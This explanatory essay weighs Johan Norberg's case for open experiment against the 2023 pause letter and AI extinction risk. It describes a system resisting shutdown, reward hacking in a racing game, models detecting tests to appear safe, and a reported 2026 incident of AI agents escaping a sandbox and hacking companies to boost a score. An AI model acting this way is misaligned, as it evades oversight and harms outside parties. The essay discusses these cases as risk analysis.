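# Johan Norberg on AI extinction risk and the 2023 pause letter

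## Who is Johan Norberg, and what did the 2023 pause letter ask for?

Johan Norberg is a Swedish author and historian of ideas, born in Stockholm in 1973, who argues for free trade, free movement and capitalism. Since March 2007 he has been a senior fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, D.C. He writes mostly about economic history, but he has also commented on artificial intelligence since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

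In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called on AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. FLI is a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, and its leaders believe that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Norberg has argued for most of his career that societies thrive when people are free to try new things and decline when fear makes them close up. The pause letter is therefore a good test of how far his argument applies.

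### Norberg's career and books

As a teenager, Norberg was an anarchist who disliked industrial society. He then discovered liberalism, in the European sense of individual rights, free markets and limited government. Liberalism "took freedom seriously", he said in a line the Cato Institute quoted when it announced his appointment. Before joining Cato, he took a master's degree in the history of ideas at Stockholm University and became head of political ideas at Timbro, a Swedish free-market think tank.

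He made his name with *In Defense of Global Capitalism*, published in Swedish in 2001, during a period of protests against the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. The book argues that free-market capitalism offers the best route out of global poverty, according to the Cato Institute's page on it. In *Progress* (2016), he argued that life expectancy, poverty, pollution and violence had all improved, and that most people's belief in the opposite was dangerous because frightened people stop supporting the free institutions that produced the progress. "Fear is the health of the state," he wrote, in a line quoted in a review by Reason, a libertarian magazine. *Open* (2020) traced progress to openness towards trade, migrants and strangers' ideas, and its loss to a tribal reflex that sets in when people feel threatened. In *The Capitalist Manifesto* (2023), he warned that a retreat from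 global capitalism would stifle growth and hurt the world's poor most. His latest book, *Peak Human* (2025), covers seven golden ages, from ancient Athens to the modern English-speaking world. According to the Cato Institute's page on the book, these societies flourished while they stayed open and declined when they withdrew.

Two ideas in these books bear on AI policy, whether or not Norberg makes the connection himself. The first is that civilization lets people use knowledge they do not themselves possess, a point from the economist Friedrich Hayek that Norberg cited at the launch of *Open*. Nobody can know in advance which new idea will work, so it helps to have many people trying different things, dropping the failures and copying the successes. This can be called "open experiment". The second is that capitalists "often do not behave well unless they have to", as Norberg wrote in a preface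 quoted in The Spectator's *A vigorous and persuasive defense of capitalism*. On the usual free-market account, competition forces them to behave well.

Much of the praise for Norberg's history comes from people close to him. Vasquez (2025), a vice president at Cato, admires his finding that each golden age ended when it "abandoned curiosity for control" in *The Real Threats to Golden Ages Come From Within*. A less enthusiastic reviewer, writing in the Dublin Review of Books (*Messy versus Tidy*), found the argument of *Peak Human* so neat that it was a little suspicious. That is a fair worry about any single explanation for seven civilizations across 2,500 years.

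### What the letter asked for

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter. They consulted two leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI-focused organizations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had no part in the drafting.

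The main request in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was that all AI labs "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released.

Training is the stage at which developers build a model's abilities by running vast amounts of data through it, before any customer sees it. FLI asked for a pause only at this stage, so companies could keep selling their existing systems and most AI research could continue. The letter does not define "more powerful", which critics questioned at once. FLI answered that the amount of computation in a training run is a good stand-in for power, so a pause could apply to runs above a set size. In 2023 that would have affected a very small group of companies, the makers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time).

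The six-month length is harder to understand. FLI admitted that the work it had in mind would take longer, but hoped the pause would get competing companies to start coordinating. When people objected that a pause would let other countries catch up, FLI replied that six months was too short for that. These answers conflict, because a pause too short for other countries to catch up is probably also too short to achieve much, unless it leads to a longer one.

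FLI also wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key actors. It thought the labs might like to slow down but feared losing ground to rivals if they did so alone, and a promise that nobody could check would not ease that fear. If the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

There was a work plan for the time gained. Labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors checking them, so that any system following the protocols would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers would turn to making existing systems more accurate, more reliable and easier to understand. Meanwhile developers would work with policymakers on a list of new institutions:

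- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks to tell real content from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research.

FLI put the burden of proof on developers, who should build powerful systems only when there are good grounds for confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. This is a demanding version of the precautionary principle, the rule that authorities may restrict a potentially very harmful activity before anyone has proved the harm. FLI did not use the term in the letter, but its precedents are restrictions of this type, on human cloning, changes to the human germline, and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. The FAQ adds the Asilomar conference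 of 1975. Biologists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms), and at the conference they agreed on rules for continuing safely. This is FLI's best example because the pause ended and the science flourished afterwards.

The pause letter had more than 1,800 signatures by 31 March 2023, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, and more than 30,000 by 21 September, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The letter's page showed 31,810 on 3 August 2026.

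### Why people signed

The thousands of people who signed the letter held differing opinions. In the spring of 2023, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology emailed 143 people, nearly all of them early signatories, to ask why they had signed. They got 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories in person. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause, and that a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter allude to. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

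Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter would make it easier for companies to justify being cautious. The roboticist Alan Winfield wanted it to get regulators' attention, and others hoped it would alert the public. Many of their worries were about the near future: convincing falsehoods, fraud with cloned voices, lost jobs, and too much power in the hands of a few firms. James Koppel, a software researcher, was in a minority in worrying most about extinction.

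Only about a quarter of the people asked took part, and they may well differ from those who didn't, so the results describe a few dozen experts, not 30,000 signatories. (Struckman and Kupiec also put the total at over 50,000, which does not fit FLI's own count.) Still, the survey shows that signing the letter is poor evidence of a belief in doom. It also bears directly on Norberg's subject, since none of the signatories who answered thought that AI could be left entirely to the free market.

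### The argument that AI could cause extinction

The word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter. FLI came closest when it asked about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and about losing control of civilization. The technical term for this kind of danger is existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A world in which people survive but can never again decide their own future would also count.

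The basic argument has three steps.

1. **AI systems may come to exceed human ability.** Many AI companies openly aim for artificial general intelligence, a system that can compete with the best humans at almost any task. FLI saw no law of nature that rules this out, though it allowed that it might be wrong.
2. **Their goals may differ from ours.** This takes no malice and no consciousness. Developers give a system an objective, and the system finds whatever satisfies it. Struckman and Kupiec use the example of a program told to maximize its score in a racing game. It may drive in circles, collecting coins that keep reappearing, and never finish the course. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of training by reward, told them that the designer cannot know beforehand which solutions such a system will hit upon. In a game this is funny. It would be less so in a system with real power over things that people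 need to live.
3. **We may then be unable to correct them.** Engineers normally fix a fault after they have seen it. For that they have to notice the fault, and they have to be able to change the system or switch it off. Developers understand little of what goes on inside a large model, so they may not notice. And a very capable system with a different goal could have a reason to resist, since a system that is off achieves nothing. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, described a possible future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right". The name for a mistake of this kind, after which nobody is left, or able, to put things right, is irrecoverable failure.

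Every step contains a "may", and the conclusion needs all of them. If each of the three steps has a probability of one half, assuming the steps before it hold, the chance of all three is one in eight. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the numbers are only an illustration. The result is still not the chance of extinction, because people might lose control of AI systems and survive.

Koppel told Struckman and Kupiec that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind. People can thus disagree about how likely extinction is and about how small a likelihood would justify stopping, so someone can think the three steps improbable and still want a pause.

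The word "doomerism" tends to obscure this distinction. Critics use it, usually dismissively, for the view that advanced AI is *likely* to destroy humanity, and they call people who hold that view doomers, as in TheWrap's headline *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*. Someone who thinks a 1% risk is reason enough to stop is making a different claim, and evidence that disaster is unlikely would not refute it.

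### The extinction statement of May 2023

People often confuse the pause letter with the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published two months later, on 30 May 2023, by the Center for AI Safety, a research organization in San Francisco. The signatories say that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

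That is the entire text. It explicitly mentions extinction, which FLI had only hinted at, and makes no specific request, such as a pause, a threshold or a regulator. Perhaps for that reason, it drew different signatories. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, pointed out that many leading figures who had not signed the March letter signed this one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

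Altman and Hassabis ran two of the labs that FLI had wanted to pause. Both signed a warning about the risk of extinction from AI and continued to develop it. A person can therefore accept the claim about extinction without supporting a pause, and an objection to one does not automatically count against the other.

### No pause followed

The labs did not pause. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) said the organizers had "lost that battle" but might be winning a longer fight over public opinion. The letter had made it normal to voice deep fears about AI and had set off arguments in many countries, including Sweden. But Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter was "virtue signaling" and had hurt its authors' credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

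On the letter's first anniversary, FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. Governments' actions encouraged him more. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and the European Parliament had passed the EU's AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter brought about, and the EU had been working on its law since well before 2023.

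Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to an FLI report covered in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). FLI now asks for more than it did in 2023. Its September 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. By August 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter.

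## What has Norberg said about AI and a pause, and how was it received?

Norberg is not known to have commented publicly on whether AI could cause human extinction, or on the pause letter, though he may have done so in his posts on X, his Swedish newspaper columns or his recent books. His few known remarks on AI come from interviews about other subjects, mostly economics and history.

### His remarks on AI

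Norberg's most detailed comments on AI date from 2023, the year of the pause letter. They appear in *My chat (+transcript) with Johan Norberg on the case for capitalism*, an interview by the economics commentator James Pethokoukis for the podcast Faster, Please! AI came up briefly twice.

The first time, they were discussing whether government, business and labor should work together more closely, as the populist writer Sohrab Ahmari had urged. Norberg thought not, and offered AI as an example. People had expected China to lead in AI, he said, but America led instead. One reason he gave was that Chinese developers have to teach their machines what *not* to say as well as what to say. The other was that America learns from foreigners. He said more than half of its top AI experts have a background or education in other countries, and almost a third come from China, but he did not say where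 he got these figures. If Americans want to win, he concluded, they have to "allow lots of Chinese to do the work for us".

This is mainly an argument for immigration, though it shows that Norberg thinks the lead in AI is worth having. Someone who thinks so may well dislike a pause, but Norberg did not draw that conclusion himself.

AI came up again at the end, when Pethokoukis asked how capitalism could do better. Norberg answered that years of low interest rates had protected businesses that should have closed, which kept money and workers away from newer industries. He said some of that money and some of those workers were now moving to "everything from mRNA technology to the new space race to AI". The trouble, he said, was a mindset and a set of regulations in which "we don't want to experiment with the new weird stuff".

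That is the closest he is known to have come to an opinion on AI policy, and it leans against restriction. But it is a single sentence about three industries, and it describes AI least accurately. A new drug needs approval and a rocket needs a launch license, but in 2023 an American company did not need permission to train a language model.

Norberg also said in the interview, "When we're fearful, we want one simple solution." He was talking about the pandemic and about people's wish to hide behind tariffs and strong governments after a run of crises. The remark could also apply to the pause letter, but he wasn't discussing it.

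He has discussed AI at greater length at least once, in an undated episode of the Curious Worldview podcast titled *Johan Norberg*. The episode notes list a segment of almost 18 minutes called "Will AI Destroy The Labour Market?". His view on jobs would not show whether he worries about extinction.

There is no sign that he has since changed his mind. He spoke to Reason again in May 2026, and the magazine's summary of the interview, *Why Populism Leads to Decline* (2026), describes him exploring "the promise of artificial intelligence" and explaining why optimism and innovation can still win. "Promise" is the magazine's word, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks about the dangers. The published descriptions of two other recent interviews, a Cato Institute podcast from December 2025 and the International Monetary Fund's *Johan Norberg on What Makes and Breaks Golden Eras* (2026), do not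 mention AI. Both interviews are about *Peak Human* and its case for openness.

### His views on regulation and on stopping things

Norberg has said far more about regulation in general. In October 2023, about seven months after the pause letter, he discussed *The Capitalist Manifesto* at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns against regulation. Nobody mentioned AI, but the host, Kent Lassman, read a passage in which Norberg writes that "regulations are always problematic, even those that are necessary", for instance to keep people safe or protect the environment.

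Norberg gives the example of a cup of coffee, which he estimates takes some 10,000 people to produce, including those who make the trucks, the plastic bags and the chemicals that keep moths off the beans. Something is always going wrong, such as a bad harvest or a supplier who doesn't deliver, and these people cope by using what they know about their own part of the work. Each ban or requirement makes coping a little slower and more expensive. He thinks the problem is worse for inventors, because the officials who wrote the rules could not have had their inventions in mind.

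Norberg therefore accepts that some safety rules are necessary, but objects that they always have drawbacks. He did not explain how to tell which rules are necessary. When Lassman asked what younger scholars should work on, Norberg made two suggestions. One was the relation between innovation and regulation, so that rules do not block entrepreneurs.

He also thinks safety rules can create danger. He told Pethokoukis that the 2008 financial crisis grew partly out of an attempt to make capitalism very safe. Regulators and central banks had steered everybody towards the same top-rated securities, so when those failed, everybody was in trouble at once. "We need decentralization partly to minimize risks like that," he said. He made a similar point at the Competitive Enterprise Institute about infant formula. Tariffs and regulations had kept production inside the United States, so problems at a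 single factory were enough to cause a national shortage.

This is probably the most useful thing he has said for guessing his view of a pause. It means he values open experiment as a protection against disaster as well as a source of growth. However, he was talking about banks and baby food, and he has not publicly applied the idea to AI labs.

On technology, Norberg usually criticizes governments that try to pick winners. He told Pethokoukis about Quaero, a search engine that European governments funded heavily in the hope of owning a "European Google". He thinks Silicon Valley succeeded because nobody had decided the results in advance. These examples are only loosely relevant to a pause, which would not pick a winner. His criticism of China is more relevant. He said the authorities there had spent the past few years destroying technology, education and gaming companies, because authoritarians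 are bad at seeing where the potential lies.

At the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Norberg described the pandemic as an accidental experiment in "degrowth", the idea that rich societies should produce and consume less. He said that probably 60 million people fell into extreme poverty in one year, while carbon dioxide emissions dropped by no more than 6%. He called doing less "a nightmare for humanity". But the lockdowns are a poor guide to the effects of an AI pause, because they closed much of the world economy, while FLI wanted a handful of companies to postpone some training runs.

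In an interview about *Peak Human* with Human Progress, a Cato Institute project, Norberg described how China's Ming dynasty took power in the 14th century after a long period of war, promising to restore stability. He said its rulers let the world's leading fleet rot in harbor, burned the maps and made foreign trade punishable by death. In his account, this brought stability but also hundreds of years of stagnation.

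Another of his examples is the Dutch Republic in 1672, when England and France invaded at the same time. A mob lynched Johan de Witt, who had led the government until shortly before, and ate parts of him. The Dutch also handed power to a strongman and purged independent thinkers from their universities.

Norberg called the double invasion "an existential moment", so he does not believe that frightened people are always imagining the danger. He objects to how they react, and said we should learn to "count to 10 when we're anxious". His advice is to wait before closing things down. A supporter of the pause letter might reply that a six-month pause is also a way of waiting, but FLI wanted developers to wait before building.

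In the same interview, Norberg came as close as he is known to have come to discussing existential risk. He said that when Rome fell, people forgot how to build aqueducts and philosophical ideas disappeared for a thousand years, and that much the same happened when Baghdad fell. Today, he said, people on every continent have access to the latest science and technology, so if some of the leading nations collapsed, others could carry on. He found this comforting and did not expect civilization to end completely this time, "unless we do something really bad".

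He didn't say what that might be. A nuclear war or an AI system that nobody could control would qualify, but it would be a guess to say he had either in mind. The remark shows that he does not rule out a complete collapse.

### How people responded

Responses to Norberg's remarks on AI are very hard to find. Even Pethokoukis did not pursue them. He went back to industrial policy after the first remark, and the conversation ended with the second.

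Reviewers of *The Capitalist Manifesto* focused on other subjects. The Economist's review, reposted as *A level Economics* (2023), called the book "a joyful counterblast" to the protectionism of the American right. It singled out Norberg's account of the pandemic as one of his most compelling examples and did not mention AI. Lassman called the passage on regulation a great one-paragraph account of why his institute exists, and Norberg told him to feel free to use it. This was a friendly audience, and nobody there asked about a technology that might do irreversible harm.

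According to Curious Worldview, Elon Musk, the book's most famous admirer, called it an excellent explanation of why capitalism is "not just successful, but morally right", and sales took off. Musk had also signed the pause letter. His praise was for Norberg's defense of capitalism and had nothing to do with AI. His example shows that someone can agree with Norberg about markets and still support a pause.

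### The argument in Sweden

Swedes had their own public argument about the dangers of AI, in which Norberg seems to have played little or no part. Max Tegmark, the Swedish-born physicist who leads FLI, gave a talk on Swedish radio in 2023. Mathias Sundin, a technology optimist and former Liberal member of parliament, took the opposing side and wrote a counter-letter. The mathematician Olle Häggström then accused Sundin of misrepresenting Tegmark. It is unclear whether Norberg signed Sundin's letter, and he is not known to have endorsed it. Sundin's arguments therefore can't be assumed to be Norberg's, even though both are Swedish liberals who are optimistic about technology.

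Sundin returned to the subject on 22 March 2024, exactly a year after the pause letter, in Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024). According to its subheading, a terrible event does not become certain just because we can imagine it. That is true, but few supporters of a pause would deny it, and it does not address Koppel's worry about a 1% chance.

Norberg's apparent absence from the Swedish AI debate is a little surprising, because people like him may have led it. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues examine how the debate developed before and after the release of ChatGPT. They start from agenda-setting theory, which deals with how some subjects come to dominate public discussion, and propose that an elite outside party politics is leading the debate while politicians stay relatively quiet. Tegmark and Häggström fit that description well, and Norberg,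 a well-known author at a think tank, would too if he had joined in.

Häggström is still calling for AI development to slow down. On 6 November 2026 the Norwegian newspaper Morgenbladet ran a six-page profile of him, which he reported on his blog the next day in *Porträtterad i Morgenbladet* (Häggström, 2026). Its headline said that the AI companies were playing Russian roulette with humanity. According to the profile, Häggström spent more than a decade in a rather obscure circle of technologists and philosophers who tried to prepare the world for superintelligence, and the fear that AI could soon kill everyone has now reached Norwegian television debates and the top of the United Nations.

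## Does the case for open experiment answer the case for a pause?

Norberg has not publicly answered Häggström or the pause letter, but his general views form an argument that would apply to both. It is a good argument against most bans on new technology. It is weaker against a pause in AI because it depends on people surviving their mistakes and learning from them, and those who fear extinction doubt that they will.

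### Norberg's argument, step by step

The first four steps are Norberg's own. He made all of these points in 2023, in his interview with Pethokoukis.

1. **Nobody knows enough to plan the best path.** Perhaps there is one solution to all our problems, Norberg said, but he doesn't know it, and neither do the people who want to coordinate the economy. So lots of people need to go looking.
2. **Progress comes from trial and error.** Tech companies fail all the time, as government projects do. But people who risk their own money find out and move on, while governments tend to spend more on the failure. In China, farmers secretly privatized their land and started village enterprises, and the Communist Party allowed more of this only after it had worked.
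3. **Fear pushes societies towards central control.** Frightened people end up with "the preferences of a few people at the top" in place of what millions have learned.
4. **Stopping experiments is expensive.** Norberg sees no other way to get the goods, services and jobs of the future. It follows, though he didn't spell it out, that much of the cost is invisible. Nobody misses a medicine that nobody invented.

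He concludes that entrepreneurs will keep finding ways out of our problems if we give them some freedom to do so.

Applying Norberg's case for open experiment to the pause letter is inference. It needs three more premises: that AI development is the kind of open experiment he admires, that a pause would be the kind of central control he fears, and that people could fix whatever went wrong. He listed AI among the new industries that money and workers should move into, which gives the first premise some support. There is no record of his views on the other two.

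The first premise fits less well than it seems to, because only a handful of companies build frontier AI, and they build it in similar ways. Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford scholar who also defends decentralized innovation, said on the Chicago Booth podcast *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable* that American tech had made "one big bet" on proprietary large language models. Norberg, who blames the 2008 financial crisis on everybody making the same bet, might also worry about this. But a pause would also be a single decision for everybody.

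The second premise is also weak. FLI first asked for a voluntary agreement and left most AI research alone, which is a much smaller intervention than burning the maps.

### Trial and error needs survivors

Norberg was talking about business when he told Pethokoukis "It's okay to fail," and he was right. When Quaero failed, Europeans went on using Google. But if an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to drop the bad idea and copy a better one.

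Decentralization may even make this kind of failure more likely. Ten banks that take different risks are safer than ten that all take the same one, because most of the damage from one failure stays at that bank. But an AI system that escaped human control would spread beyond the company that built it, so having ten companies would mean ten chances of disaster.

Häggström argues in *The overlooked divide in the AI debate* that nobody can identify the last safe moment to stop, so people will stop either too early or too late, and he would far rather it were too early. That is reasonable if the danger is real, but the same could be said of any technology for which somebody can imagine a fatal accident. The argument also needs some reason to think that AI could get out of control before anyone noticed.

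In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that it could. They mean "normal" in the way that electricity is normal. It transformed the economy, but it did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factories had to reorganize around it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of road tests had to be safe enough to justify the next.

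On this view, slow adoption gives people time to find faults while they are small. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the owner would switch it off, the maker would redesign it, and nobody would put it in charge of anything important.

Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer resilience to prohibition. Resilience is a society's capacity to take a shock and keep working. They would rather fight fraudulent emails with spam filters and safer browsers, for example, than with AI models that refuse to write persuasive messages. If a society depends on keeping powerful AI in a few hands, one leak can undo the whole defense. Their position is close to Norberg's case for decentralization, though they are keener on regulation than he is and call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one.

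Gradual use exposes faults only if the system doesn't hide them, and some leading models have already shown some deception. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but see deception as an engineering problem that AI can help solve. Häggström (2025) is less hopeful in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He argues that a test result is worthless if the model can tell it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. He adds that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet.

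The other weak point is that slow adoption by hospitals and factories doesn't slow down the AI companies themselves. They already use their models to write much of the code for new ones, and they don't need to wait for anyone else to reorganize. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the related objection that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that doesn't make AI a normal technology.

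On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They did it to score higher on a cybersecurity test. So a system can do harm outside the company while its developers are still testing it, which supports FLI's decision to focus on development. But people did notice, and Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training, which is roughly how trial and error should work. The incident doesn't show that the agents wanted power, nor whether anyone would catch a much more capable system in time.

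Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of their own remedies, such as openly released models and competing regulators, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue these remedies cautiously and be ready to change course. Their reply to the survivor problem therefore depends on their forecast that there will be time to change course.

### Past false alarms and the burden of proof

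Norberg's history books describe many societies that closed up out of fear and regretted it. Kapoor and Narayanan give a more recent example from computing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

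Some people already count AI among the false alarms. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". In Sweden, the technology columnist Björn Jeffrey dismissed a warning from the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 as "today's cry wolf", because the company had been saying similar things for three years. Häggström replied that three years is not a long time to warn about something so important. He also pointed out that many independent researchers share the concern, so it doesn't much matter whether Anthropic is sincere.

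False alarms are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they are a poor guide to the risk of human extinction, because if a past warning of it had come true, nobody would be here to count it.

Häggström's best example is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them looked into it and thought it very unlikely, but in their report, dated 1946, they still called further work "highly desirable". We now know that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited, but the people in charge didn't know that when they went ahead. Their decision may therefore have been reckless, even though the alarm was false.

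Defenders of experiment can answer that whoever wants to stop a technology bears the burden of proof. Kapoor and Narayanan think precaution is sometimes justified but needs a stronger case than usual, because it restricts people before there is clear evidence of harm. They find a restriction harder to justify if it falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or if a government bypasses normal lawmaking to impose it.

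They were writing mainly about criminals and terrorists misusing AI, and their reasons apply only partly to the case for a pause. A company is responsible if it loses control of its own system, but not directly responsible when a stranger uses its model to commit a crime. A pause that was voluntary or passed by a parliament would not bypass normal lawmaking either. The lack of clear evidence remains a serious problem for the pause.

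Häggström, by contrast, thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. More evidence about AI would help settle how large the risk is, but not who should get the benefit of the doubt in the meantime, which depends partly on whose lives are at stake.

### Who may take the risk?

Häggström asks his readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest family members. A drawbridge ahead has started to rise, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would say no.

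Häggström sees three differences between the driver and the head of an AI company. Nobody knows the probability of disaster from a new AI model, the stakes with AI are vastly greater on both sides, and only the driver asked. He thinks all three call for more restraint from the AI company. In a later essay, *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (2026), he objected to eight billion people risking annihilation because a few thousand developers in Northern California won't hold back.

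Norberg's own account of markets makes this objection stronger. He told Pethokoukis that trial and error works when "you're risking your own resources". Someone who opens a bad restaurant mostly loses their own money. An AI company that risked human extinction would endanger everyone, including people who never bought anything from it. Someone who believes in individual rights has good reason to object to that, though Norberg has not drawn this conclusion.

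Häggström admits that hardly any large project could go ahead if consent meant giving every person a veto. He asks instead for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, but it is hard to say when a country would have met that standard.

He does not demand zero risk either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction, because AI might also save us from other disasters. Häggström warns that such risks add up. If every new model carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would have about a 49% chance of surviving 35 of them.

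A weakness of the taxi example is that five minutes are worth almost nothing. If one of the passengers were bleeding to death and the hospital were on the other side of the bridge, jumping might be the right choice. Whether AI is more like this second case depends on how much would be lost by delaying.

### What would six months cost?

A pause could do a lot of harm. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, some people who die during a delay would otherwise have lived.

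Here is a rough sum. The numbers are invented for illustration, and neither Norberg nor FLI has used them. Suppose a six-month pause delays medical progress enough to cost 3 million lives. About 60 million people die each year, so this assumes that AI would otherwise have prevented one death in ten over six months. On the other side are the 8 billion people who would die in an extinction. The pause breaks even when

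3 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.000375, or 0.0375 percentage points.

A pause that lowered the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.9625% would therefore save as many lives, on average, as it cost.

| Effect of the pause on extinction risk | Expected lives saved by the change in risk | Net effect after 3 million deaths from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 0.01 points | −0.8 million | −3.8 million |
| No change | 0 | −3 million |
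| Cuts it by 0.01 points | 0.8 million | −2.2 million |
| Cuts it by 0.0375 points | 3 million | 0 |
| Cuts it by 0.1 points | 8 million | +5 million |

The break-even point stays low even if we assume the pause would have led to many more deaths. If AI could have prevented *every* death in those six months, about 30 million, the pause would need to cut extinction risk by 0.375 percentage points to break even.

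So the most important question is whether a pause would reduce the risk at all, and the size of the medical benefit matters less. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% should still reject a pause that would not reduce it. A pause might achieve nothing if researchers made no progress on safety in the meantime, and it might raise the risk if only the careful companies observed it.

The sum also leaves out lost economic growth, which Norberg would probably mention first, and lost freedom. It doesn't count future generations either. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10 quadrillion people could still live on Earth. Counting them lowers the break-even point to about three in ten billion, so almost any imaginable benefit would justify a pause. Many people take such results as a sign that the method is flawed. Häggström is also wary of multiplying tiny probabilities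 by huge numbers, and he thinks the lives of people now alive are reason enough to act.

The same calculation also doesn't settle when to stop pausing. It would support a second six-month pause if that cut the risk by another 0.0375 points, and then a third. Frey fears that established companies will take control of barriers to new technology and keep them in place for a long time.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. Insurers can price car accidents because there have been millions of them, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, and experts' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. They compare the risk of catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals to the risk from the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but more measurements ruled that out. They argue that the true risk from AI may also be zero, and that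 research could help to find out. This is a fair criticism of the calculation, but it also supports taking some time to do the research.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

The people building AI have become much more open to slowing down since 2023. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not yet ask for a slowdown. OpenAI backed the idea as a company, saying it expected that the world might need to slow AI development at some point (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

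Anyone who shares Norberg's respect for local knowledge should take these employees seriously, since they know things about AI systems that no outside planner does. But people don't learn how likely extinction is, or whether a pause would prevent it, from working on a model.

Amodei went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks AI can be built safely. Yet he wants Congress to slow the companies down. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that one of his proposals would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training.

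Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its goals match what people want). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later ones more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Six weeks is about a quarter of the pause FLI asked for. The delay shows that a leading company can hold back without waiting for its rivals, which some opponents of a pause thought unrealistic. It doesn't show that the model became any safer, and the account comes from the head of a company that had gone public less than two weeks earlier.

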